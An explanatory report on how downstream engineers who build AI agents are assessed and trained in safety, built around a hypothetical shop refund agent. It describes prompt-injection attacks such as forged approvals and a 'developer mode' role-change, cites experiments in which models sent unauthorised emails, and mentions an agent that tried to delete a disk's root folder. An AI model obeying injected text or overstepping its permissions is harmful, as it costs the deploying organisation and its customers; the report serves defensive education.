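# How safety competence among downstream AI application engineers is assessed and built

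## Who builds on other companies' AI models, and what is left for them to secure?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Far more people work as downstream engineers, who rent a model over the internet or download one and connect it to an organisation's data, systems and customers. The organisation that trained the model is called the model provider. Safety competence is the knowledge, skill and working conduct that downstream engineers need to keep an application from causing harm or coming under someone else's control. It matters more than it did a few years ago, when most people used language models only as chatbots, which just answer questions. Engineers now also build AI agents, which are applications in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps through software tools.

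Refunds are a typical job for an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, lists refund approval among the decisions that call for too much judgement to write down as fixed rules. Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model receives the email, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, which are functions it can call to find an order, pay a refund or send a reply. The model calls the order lookup, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result, which shows that the kettle cost £40 and arrived four days ago. The model then calls the refund tool and writes to the customer.

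Nobody set that sequence in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says an agent differs from a fixed script because the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person. The refund agent may reach the order system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic created MCP and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through that standard.

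### The chain of suppliers

Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and checks the model works under), the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. Several companies usually supply these parts. The table sets out the supply chain for the refund agent. It draws on the division of responsibilities in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading model developers.

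| Party | Part in the refund agent | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model | The model's behaviour and resistance to attack; the usage policy, meaning the contract rules on what customers may do with it |
| Cloud platform | Rents the model to the shop | Hosting, accounts, access keys |
| Framework or tool supplier | Wrote the software that runs the loop, or the MCP server for orders | The settings on offer and their defaults; the tools' code |
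| Downstream engineer | Put the parts together | Instructions, choice of tools, permissions, checks, records |
| Deploying organisation | The shop | Refund rules, staff time for approvals, whether the agent runs at all |
| User | The customer | What the email contains |

One company can appear in several rows. Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026* reports that more than 1,500 customers have used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications. Google (2026) offers managed agents and supplies both the model and the infrastructure, which leaves the engineer less to set up and inspect.

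*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia, where thirty experts found it hard to say who controlled a given decision once a workflow combined parts from different parties. When something goes wrong, a supervisor may see only the agent's final output even though the decisive event was an earlier tool call, and another company may hold the log of that call. If the refund agent pays the wrong person, the shop's engineer may need records from the cloud platform and the payment service, and should have arranged access to them beforehand.

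### Who the engineers are, and how many

Product teams in large firms have it easiest because they can usually get help from security and legal staff. Consultancies build and run so many agents that one bad template can spread widely. According to Microsoft, the IT services firm Atos is building, operating and governing about 19,000 agents on Microsoft's platforms. An independent developer may have to do all the engineering, testing and security work alone.

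Employees who don't consider themselves engineers can also build agents, using no-code tools that let them fill in forms and describe the task in ordinary language. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that in November 2025, over 80% of those companies had active agents built with Microsoft's low-code and no-code tools. An agent counts as active if it is in production and, within 28 days, a person used it or it ran by itself at least once, so the figure measures how widely the tools have spread more than how much work the agents do. Microsoft also reports that non-technical employees made many of these agents, and that only 47% of organisations have dedicated security controls for generative AI.

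There seems to be no direct count of downstream engineers. The nearest evidence comes from SlashData, which surveys software developers. In its *Progression of how developers engage with AI*, 32% of professional developers were adding AI functionality to applications in early 2026, up from 23% in the third quarter of 2024. Of these, 67% used open models, 51% used proprietary models and 21% used models built by themselves or their team (some used more than one kind). Only 9% of all developers surveyed built and trained models. *14 software developer trends & insights you need to know* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) reports that half of the professionals who integrate AI into applications have put agents into production.

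Together, those shares suggest that about one professional developer in six has put an agent into production. The total number of developers worldwide is uncertain. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* puts it at 48.4 million and Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* at 27 million, so one in six would be roughly four to eight million people. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for professionals to totals that may include amateurs, which pushes it up, and leaves out most no-code builders, which pushes it down. OpenAI (2025) put the number of developers who had built with its products at 4 million, but that figure does not separate agents from other applications. The number of people who have put an agent into production is probably several million, and the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

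### What the engineer decides

Whoever builds the refund agent must decide which tools it gets, what permissions and credentials go with them, which actions need a person's approval, what to log, and how to test the agent and shut it down.

The tools come first because they determine the worst that can happen. The refund agent doesn't need to delete orders or change delivery addresses, but an engineer who connects the whole order system through a ready-made MCP server may let it do both. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write data as well as read it, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The refund tool rates as high risk, while order lookup rates low on most of these criteria, although it exposes personal data.

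Least privilege means giving an agent only the data and permissions that its task requires. Instead of accepting any amount and any bank account, a refund tool could accept only an order number and pay back no more than the purchase price to the card the customer used. The restricted tool would handle a refund for a cracked kettle just as well. The same principle applies to credentials, the keys and passwords that let the agent into other systems. If the engineer gives the agent an administrator's key to save time, the agent can do whatever the administrator can.

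A guardrail is a check around a model that filters or blocks inputs, outputs or actions. Human approval is a step at which a person must confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Both need careful setup. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the engineer marks the tool that cancels orders as needing approval, and the run stops there until the application approves or rejects the action. The sample code prints the name of the pending action and approves it on the next line. This demonstrates the mechanism, but if an engineer copies the code unchanged, the run will pause without anyone reviewing the action. The guide also warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so it advises putting the check beside the tool that could cause harm. By default, it explains, guardrails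 run at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already be working when a check fails.

Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum worries about approvals that create only an illusion of oversight. A shop might approve refunds under £50 automatically and send larger ones to a member of staff, but someone would then have to watch for repeated refunds just below the limit.

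Logging makes such a pattern visible. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. David C adds that failed calls deserve attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Testing this agent would mean running it on old emails and deliberately hostile ones, then repeating the tests whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. Planning for a shutdown would mean deciding who may order it at the weekend, which key to revoke, and what happens to refunds in progress.

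### An attacker, and an honest customer

Security failures, in which someone subverts the agent, need separate treatment from safety failures. The typical method is prompt injection, in which text from a user or an outside source makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. For example, a fraudster might email the shop to claim that a manager has already agreed to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. If the agent treats the claim as authorization and pays, the shop loses money to an attack.

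In a safety failure, the agent does harm with no attacker present. For example, an honest customer reports a cracked kettle and asks in the same email whether the shop could also refund the delivery charges on three earlier orders. The shop's rules cover the kettle but don't mention past delivery charges, and the agent refunds everything.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) provides experimental evidence for something close to this. It tested email assistants on 100 scenarios in which a colleague's message contained one request that the assistant had authority to carry out and another, to write to an outside contact, that it did not. None of the scenarios involved an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the assistant's instructions added that outside communication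 needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The scenarios were artificial and written by a model, but one added sentence made a striking difference. The downstream engineer is responsible for writing that sentence for the refund agent.

The honest customer's email contains no hostile text for a filter to detect, but a cap on the refund tool limits the loss in both cases.

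### Why a better-trained model does not finish the job

David C argues that model providers may never train the problem away completely, comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can handle commands and data separately. A language model instead receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model more likely to follow the shop's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will.

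Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further, arguing that even an agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data would be vulnerable, because the fraudster's email can make a claim that might be true without giving any instruction. Their formal argument compares two cases: the manager approved the refund in the first, and the fraudster made up the approval in the second. If the agent can verify nothing that distinguishes the cases, it observes the same thing in both and so must pay with the same probability, *p*. The fraud then succeeds with probability *p*, and the honest customer goes without a refund with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to one, so training can lower one only by raising the other.

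Engineers can reduce this ambiguity by changing what the agent can check. If managers record their approvals in the order system, and the engineer gives the agent a tool for reading those records, the agent can tell a true claim of approval from a forged one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair will always exist, since that depends on what can be verified in each deployment. The "always" in their title therefore rests on a forecast that such ambiguity will become more common as agents work more independently. Some ambiguity will surely remain, since neither the agent nor a human clerk could tell from the email whether the kettle was cracked on arrival.

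Their experiments show how wide the gap can be when an agent has no means of checking. An attacking model had the email assistant's instructions and could revise its message up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised messages. The successful messages also worked unchanged on three other models in 63% to 93% of cases, so switching providers would have offered little protection.

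Safety training had mixed results. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Neither sent any email in response to 4,300 ordinary, human-written injections. But when the user had asked only for a summary and the incoming message claimed prior authorisation, the original model sent an unauthorised email 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. These results cover one training method on one fairly old model, so they don't show that training is useless. The choice of model also seems to matter a great deal against attackers who do not try very hard, since Claude's rate on the unrevised messages was 0.67%.

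Model providers have a commercial reason to stress what their customers must do for themselves, so Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are "not a guarantee" might be weak evidence on its own. David C, who has no model to sell, is blunter and advises engineers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use. He also advises them to constrain the agent with ordinary software whose limits an email cannot override, and researchers have worked out several designs for doing so. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. For the shop, that could mean the agent looks up the order and drafts the refund, and a member of staff pays it.

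## What would show that such an engineer is competent?

A competent engineer reliably makes sound decisions about tools, permissions and checks, including for agents unlike any they have built before. Building one safe refund agent doesn't prove competence, because the engineer may have copied a good template without understanding it. An assessor needs to know what can go wrong, what the engineer should be able to do about it, and how to find out whether they can.

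### What can go wrong

The best-known lists of these risks come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking for applications that use language models. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) set out a separate list for agents, whose development they helped lead.

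| | Language model applications (2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Goal hijack: hidden text redirects the agent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse: the agent does damage with a legitimate tool |
| 3 | Excessive agency: more functions, permissions or independence than the job needs | Identity and privilege abuse: for example, leaked credentials widen the agent's reach |
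| 4 | Supply chain risks | Supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a poisoned MCP server |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service | Memory and context poisoning: planted text changes later behaviour |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure: the application leaks text meant to stay hidden | Cascading failures |
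| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search that feeds documents to the model | Human-agent trust exploitation: polished explanations win approval for harmful actions |
| 10 | Improper output handling: software uses the model's output unchecked | Rogue agents: concealment and self-directed action |

OWASP (2026) checked experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for its newer ranking, and the two did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not reach the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if practitioners overrated the threat.

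Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. It may be the most useful entry for the refund agent's engineer because it covers damaging actions whether or not an attacker is involved.

### What the engineer has to do about it

Six abilities cover most of the work: modelling threats, limiting permissions, separating untrusted text from actions, testing against attack, monitoring, and responding to failure.

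Threat modelling means working out who might attack an application, how they could reach it and what they would gain. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine ways in which prompt injections differ. For example, an attack may come from a trusted or an untrusted source, arrive whole or in pieces, and act at once or wait for a condition. It may also try to change the agent itself. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on customers, and a fraudster sends an email claiming to be pre-approved for all refunds. A control on what untrusted emails can trigger would block a refund that day. But if the agent copies the claim into its notes, it may treat the claim as the shop's own guidance a month later. An engineer who had thought of this would also control what the agent can write to its notes.

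OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* separates three faults: functions the job doesn't need, permissions wider than the job needs, and high-impact actions that nobody confirms. In one example, a tool meant only to read data connects to a database through an account that can also change and delete records. The remedy is to restrict the account in the database itself, so that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. OWASP also advises running each action with the permissions of the user concerned, so that an agent handling one customer's email can't reach another customer's orders.

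Experts don't seem to regard permissions as a solved problem. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked areas where progress would do most for AI security, and they put permission frameworks for agents third in importance.

Engineers who test only against a published benchmark can easily overestimate their application's security. Chang and colleagues examined nine prompt injection benchmarks and found that most covered a small part of the range of attacks. Even together, the nine left 13% of the possible pairs of attack features untested. The researchers also generated variants of 40 cases from AgentDojo, one of the nine, and some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original cases. A competent engineer therefore writes tests from the application's own threat model. For the refund agent, these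 would include forged approvals, claims split across two emails, and instructions that take effect only when the customer writes again.

OWASP says that monitoring and rate limits won't prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. If the shop allows at most five automatic refunds an hour, each of up to £40, a fraudster who finds a flaw at 8 p.m. can take up to £2,400 by 8 a.m. Without the limit, the loss depends on how fast the agent works. Whoever responds in the morning has to revoke the agent's key, trace the payments, fix the flaw and add the attack to the tests.

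### Six patterns for separating untrusted text from actions

This is the most technical of the six abilities. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions that the engineer wrote. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends the result to the user. The result never goes back to the model, so hostile text in it can't influence the model.

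Plan-then-execute lets the model see results, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. If a user asks an assistant to email today's calendar to the boss, the model plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it sees any calendar entry. A hostile entry can still change the email's text, but it can't add a step or, in this example, change the recipient.

The map-reduce pattern suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate copy of the model, without access to harmful tools, reads each document and returns a very restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. When an agent is collecting invoices, a hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

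The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this idea. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer either follows a strictly limited format or goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. An ordinary program called an orchestrator replaces the variable with its value when the tool runs.

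Code-then-execute extends this approach by having the model write a short program before any untrusted text arrives. The program calls the tools and passes the untrusted text to models that have no tools. Hostile text can still corrupt the content of a message the program sends, as it can with a fixed plan.

Context minimisation is a defence against a hostile user. Software turns the customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before the model writes its reply. If the question contained a hidden instruction to offer a huge discount, the model no longer has that instruction when it receives the prices.

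Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, from a furniture shop's chatbot to a coding assistant, and recommend combining design patterns. They reason about the designs but do not measure attack rates or losses of usefulness. The patterns' guarantees cover only which actions untrusted text can trigger, so the text itself may still be false.

### Two of the patterns in the refund agent

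An action-selector version might have four actions: report an order's status, refund a damaged item, explain the returns policy, or pass the email to staff. The model reads the email about the cracked kettle and picks the refund. Software then finds the order on that customer's account, checks that it is recent and not already refunded, returns the purchase price to the original card and sends a standard reply. A forged manager's approval achieves nothing, because none of the actions accepts an approval from an email.

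The drawback is that the model's input never includes the order. If the customer bought two kettles, the model can't use that fact to check with them which one cracked. A customer who also asks about old delivery charges gets a partial answer or waits for staff. In their furniture shop example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect a strict list to block legitimate requests that its developers didn't foresee.

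With the dual LLM pattern, a quarantined model would turn the email into a short form containing the order number, one of five reasons for the complaint, and whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. Software checks that each field holds a permitted value. The privileged model receives the form and the order's date, items and price, but never the email. It can still generate a reply that asks which kettle cracked or offers a replacement. This keeps the agent more useful, but it requires a second model call for every email and more software to build and maintain. The privileged model also receives nothing from the email that doesn't fit the form. If the customer mentions that water ran into a wall socket, the form may record only "damaged", and nobody learns of the hazard unless the engineer included a field for it.

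Neither design catches a fraudster who claims the kettle is cracked, so the shop still needs caps, checks on repeat claims and perhaps photographs. Plan-then-execute would fit the job poorly because the agent has to read the email before it can decide whether to pay. A list of steps fixed beforehand would include a refund either every time or never. An engineer who can explain this problem has shown more skill than one who can only name the six patterns.

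### Public skills frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE Framework, a public catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and skills. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) filled in the framework's AI security area with 70 statements of what a person should know and 20 of what they should be able to do. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* had described the area as broad and basic, with AI content for particular jobs to follow. The only job that *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added concerns supply chain risk rather than building agents.

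SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* is a closer match. It applies the seven levels of responsibility in SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, to a European set of AI job profiles. One is the AI Application Developer, who adds models to applications. The developer's description runs from level 2, assisting with code, to level 5, leading the work, and mentions security only at level 5. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out a similar progression in *Skills in Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which includes a skill in building applications around existing models. The skill's description first mentions controls and safeguards against model risks at the intermediate level, although a chapter on ethics and governance applies to everyone.

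This ordering makes sense in a large firm, where a junior developer works beside a security specialist. SFIA has a separate profile for that specialist and tells organisations to adapt its levels to their circumstances. The ordering makes much less sense for an independent developer who is new to the work and already has access to a shop's refund system. Anyone, however junior, who can connect an agent to a system that handles real money needs to know how to limit the agent's permissions.

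### Five ways of assessing competence

These frameworks can guide what an assessor looks for, but the assessor still has to choose a method. The costs in this table are rough estimates for an agent as simple as the refund agent.

| Method | What it measures | How it misleads | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What engineers believe, or will admit, about their skills and habits | People can't report neglecting a risk they have never heard of, and they like to look good | Minutes per person |
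| Knowledge test | Whether they can recall or recognise a right answer | The question points to the risk, which real work rarely does | About an hour per person, plus experts to keep the questions current |
| Observed building task | What they build when someone sets them a realistic job | People take more care when watched, and one task covers few situations | Half a day or more per person, a realistic test system and trained markers |
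| Code inspection | The safeguards in one finished agent | Important settings may sit outside the code, and a colleague, template or AI assistant may have supplied the good parts | Hours of expert time, plus access to private code and settings |
| Outcomes in use | What happened once the agent was working | Luck, unnoticed failures and differences in how often attackers try | Months of good records, with customers exposed to any failures |

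Suppose two engineers, Amira and Ben, each submit a refund agent. Amira scores 92% on a written test and Ben 68%. Amira's agent connects to the order database through an administrator's account, the one she had available during development, and she instructed the model to access only the order in question. Ben's agent looks up orders through a read-only account and issues refunds through a separate tool capped at the purchase price.

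The two would probably score the same on a questionnaire. Both would tick a box saying that they apply least privilege, and Amira would mean it, because she told the model to stay within its task. Self-reports can still show which skills people feel they need. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity, in which AI topped the list of security teams' skills needs at 41%, but that figure doesn't show which people lack the skill.

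Amira scores well above Ben on the written test. She can define excessive agency and pick the restricted account out of four options, while Ben has forgotten half of the terms. The test has measured her knowledge correctly, but an employer who used her score to predict what she builds would choose the more dangerous agent.

In a building task, an examiner could supply an order database, an administrator's key that works immediately, and instructions for creating a restricted account in ten minutes. The brief would ask for a working refund agent without mentioning security. Amira uses the administrator's key and Ben creates the restricted account, so Ben does better. If the brief had asked for a secure agent, Amira might have created the account too, and the examiner would have learned only that she can do it when reminded. The examiner should also allow whatever AI coding assistants the engineers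 use at work, so that the result reflects what engineer and assistant produce together, as they would at the shop.

Code inspection may or may not reveal Amira's mistake. If both programs contain the same line, which opens the database with credentials stored elsewhere, an inspector who reads only the code would see no difference between them. Listing what each account is allowed to do would expose the mistake within minutes. Complete access to the database is a glaring fault. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it, together with freedom to run any code, as their example of a database agent with no AI security at all.

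Incident counts are a poor guide to one engineer's skill when serious failures are rare and some agents attract more attacks than others. Amira may well have a better record than Ben for these reasons. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone exploits her agent's access. She then has about an 89% chance (0.98⁶) of a clean record after six months. Meanwhile, a fraudster might get £40 from Ben's agent by lying about a kettle. Ben would then have one recorded loss and Amira would probably have none, even though a single failure of his agent can lose at most the price of an order, while hers could delete every order the shop holds.

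An employer choosing between these assessments would probably get the most from a building task that doesn't mention security, followed by a check of what the agent's accounts have permission to do. A knowledge test is useful for finding gaps that training could fill.

### What a validated test would need

An employer could rely on the test's scores only if there were evidence that they were reliable and valid. Reliable scores are consistent, so two markers should give the same agent similar marks, and an engineer should do about as well on a second, equivalent task. Valid scores support the conclusion that people draw from them, which here is that high scorers build safer agents at work. The NICE Framework and the SFIA and IMDA documents can't replace such a test because they describe skills without measuring anyone's. The SecureAI programme, a US government scheme for university courses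 on protecting AI systems, can't replace it either. The programme had validated three institutions by July 2026, but a validated course is only indirect evidence of any one graduate's competence.

Collecting the validity data would be hard because the outcomes are noisy. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and an outcome can't be expected to exceed √(*r*₁ × *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the reliability of the test and *r*₂ is the reliability of the outcome measure. If the test had a reliability of 0.8 and a year's incident records had a reliability of 0.2, the ceiling would be √0.16, or 0.4, even if the test measured exactly the right skill. Researchers could raise that ceiling by having the same team attack several of each engineer's working agents under the same conditions and comparing the damage with the engineer's earlier test score.

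## What do engineers understand about the risks of the agents they build?

There is no validated test of what engineers understand about these risks, so the most direct evidence comes from interviews. In four studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers interviewed 108 people: developers at IBM, independent developers in China, AI developers across Europe, and builders of agents that write software. Interviews rely on self-report, but an interviewer can press for examples and notice which risks people never mention.

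An engineer can leave a risk unaddressed for different reasons. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why ordinary computer users ignore expert security advice, and sorts the reasons into awareness, motivation and ability. Awareness is knowing about a threat and the measures that counter it. Motivation is being willing to take those measures despite their drawbacks. Ability is knowing when and how to apply them correctly.

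Suppose an engineer connects the refund agent through an administrator's account. They may never have thought about what an attacker could do with that access. They may have thought about it and decided that a restricted account wasn't worth delaying the launch. Or they may have tried to create a restricted account but got the permissions wrong. The agent is exposed in all three cases, but a talk on the dangers of administrator accounts would help only in the first.

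*I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to people who build AI products. The fit is imperfect because someone who starts using a password manager protects themselves, while an engineer who restricts the refund agent spends their own time protecting the shop and its customers. Motivation is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle for engineers than for the users Das and colleagues had in mind.

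### Which risks come to mind

The IBM study used the same framework for agents. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of an agent. In a questionnaire before the interview, the developers described their agent, chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, such as accountability or privacy and security, and rated how relevant the associated risks were to their product. The risks came from a published catalogue called the AI Risk Atlas. In an interview of about an hour, the developers then described recent team discussions about each principle and ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant.

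Finally, they drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, its causes and the controls meant to block them go on the left, and its consequences and the controls meant to limit them go on the right. For wrongly paid refunds, a forged approval might go on the left with a check against the order system, and lost money would go on the right with an hourly limit on refunds.

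The most common worry was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised, often because an early error can spread through an agent's later steps. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information, 10 about attacks on the agent's tools and data, and 8 about agents breaking the rules set for them. Some of these worries came from experience. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a disk.

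Lee and colleagues conclude that developers notice the risks closest to their product's success and pay less attention to wider ones, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. The evidence on privacy is mixed, since the leaks that 14 developers worried about could include customers' data. The interviews also centred on the three principles each developer had picked, so a developer who cared about jobs but ranked them fourth would have had little chance to mention them.

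Developers interviewed in China mentioned attacks much less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers for *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, meaning people who start and publish their own projects, alone or in small teams, without an employer or client. The researchers advertised mainly on the social media platforms Rednote and WeChat, received 80 responses to a screening survey, and invited the 28 respondents who had independently built at least one agent. Only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy.

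Only one developer of the 28 brought up prompt injection without being asked about it. That developer compared it to traditional database attacks, the comparison David C warns against.

The figure of one in 28 counts only the developers who thought of the risk unprompted, not everyone who would have recognised it. Eight developers saw that someone could attack their agent, for example by using crafted prompts to extract its private documents. One had watched a viewer type "developer mode" into the live comments and tell a digital presenter that it was now a cat, and the presenter started meowing. Another had learned how to counter prompt injection in company training. So Zhang and colleagues go a little far when they describe the developers as blind to prompt injection. Still, unprompted recall is probably the better guide to practice, because an engineer who is building alone has nobody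 to name the risk.

Eleven of the 28 interviewees hadn't heard of threats such as model evasion or model reverse engineering, even when the interviewers named them. An attacker evades a model by crafting an input it will misjudge, and reverse engineers a model by reconstructing it or its workings. This gap is less worrying for people who rent their models, because reverse engineering is mostly the model provider's problem.

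The independent developers did worry about bad output, such as invented facts, copyright problems, and an educational agent telling a child how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues say that the developers mistook the limitations of models for security and privacy risks. But an agent that gives a child dangerous instructions is a safety failure. The developers were right to worry about that, but they should also have considered risks beyond bad output.

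IBM's developers may understand attacks better than independent developers do, but the apparent difference could also come from how the two studies asked. IBM developers who picked security as a concern had already read a description of attacks on an agent's tools and data in the questionnaire, whereas the independent developers began with an open question.

Developers also disagree about which privacy risks are most urgent. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 for *We are not Future-ready* (2025). Eleven integrated AI features into other systems, as downstream engineers do, and the other 14 worked directly on AI systems. The 25 developers ranked five kinds of privacy risk by urgency and produced 23 different orders.

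The developers produced about as many different orders as they would have by ranking the risks at random. Five items can go in 120 different orders, so the expected number of different orders from 25 random rankings is 120 × (1 − (119/120)²⁵), or about 23. The average ranks were also close to the middle, from 2.72 for harmful misuse to 3.28 for attacks that extract private data from a model. The developers may still have understood the risks. The interviewers deliberately left open whether "risk" meant risk to users, developers or businesses, so two well-informed people could have answered different questions.

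Earlier research on machine learning security had already found low awareness among practitioners. Zhang and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who found practitioners unequipped to handle attacks on their models, and Boenisch and colleagues (2021), who found low general awareness of security and privacy. Bieringer and colleagues (2022) found that practitioners confused attacks specific to machine learning with traditional ones, and Mink and colleagues (2023) found that they lacked educational resources and institutional motivation. Lee, Gao and colleagues later found that few of 35 practitioners at 25 companies knew of the privacy harms specific to AI, although all of them had taken part in privacy work. Zhang and colleagues contrast their independent developers with better-informed machine learning practitioners, but these findings make that contrast look doubtful.

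### Where they learn about security

Most of the independent developers had picked up what they knew informally. They followed news about data leaks and looked for practical help on social media and on the video site Bilibili. They also asked friends, former colleagues and AI chatbots. Five of the 28 drew on habits from corporate jobs, a few read research papers, and one said they based their judgements on "a kind of guessing plus experience". Social media may feature prominently partly because 26 of the 28 were recruited through Rednote and WeChat.

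They also learned from their users. One developer of agents for children interviewed parents beforehand and found that they feared their data would leak. Users can tell developers what they care about but are a poor source of information about attacks. A customer of the refund agent will complain about a rude reply but is unlikely to notice that a stranger could make the agent reveal the customer's address.

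Twenty-one of the 28 developers rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before connecting their agent to another company's service. One explained that they would need the service whatever the document said. That is reasonable when a lone developer can't negotiate the terms, but these documents may be the only place where a provider explains what it does with the data it receives. A developer who hasn't read them can't accurately tell users what happens to that data. Even reading them may not be enough, since 13 developers found the platforms' operations opaque, with little or no information about what data the platforms collect.

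Working for a large company doesn't seem to solve the problem. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software, yet 9 of the 35 IBM developers studied by Lee and colleagues said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. One said they had "zero resources available", and another said few senior people had built agents and could be consulted. The study didn't assess how well IBM's governance covered agents, so it's unclear whether the guidance was missing or just hadn't reached these teams.

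In Europe, 14 of the 25 developers wanted clearer regulations, standards or guidelines, 11 wanted better tools, and 10 wanted more education for developers, users and lawyers. One said there was no clear advice on "what is okay, what is not okay". Developers who ask for such advice recognize a gap in their knowledge, which puts them ahead of a developer who has never heard of prompt injection.

### What safeguards cost

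Engineers who recognise a risk still have to decide whether to spend time on it. When IBM's developers explained their rankings, 14 said they prioritised risks that would make the agent worse at its task. Thirteen considered whether users would adopt the product, 12 considered failures in production, and 11 considered legal compliance.

They also tended to rank a risk higher if nobody yet knew how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked easy. This makes sense if the ranking guides research and someone still carries out the easy fixes. Otherwise, a simple fix such as creating a restricted database account could be left undone for months because the risk it addresses ranks low.

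Of the 35 developers, 22 cited engineering effort, the most common obstacle. Guardrails, rules on tool access and protections for the agent's memory add complexity to an already complicated system, and engineers have to maintain them as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that safeguards could make the agent less useful. Ten mentioned competing business priorities, 9 mentioned time pressure, and 6 mentioned the expense of running extra checks.

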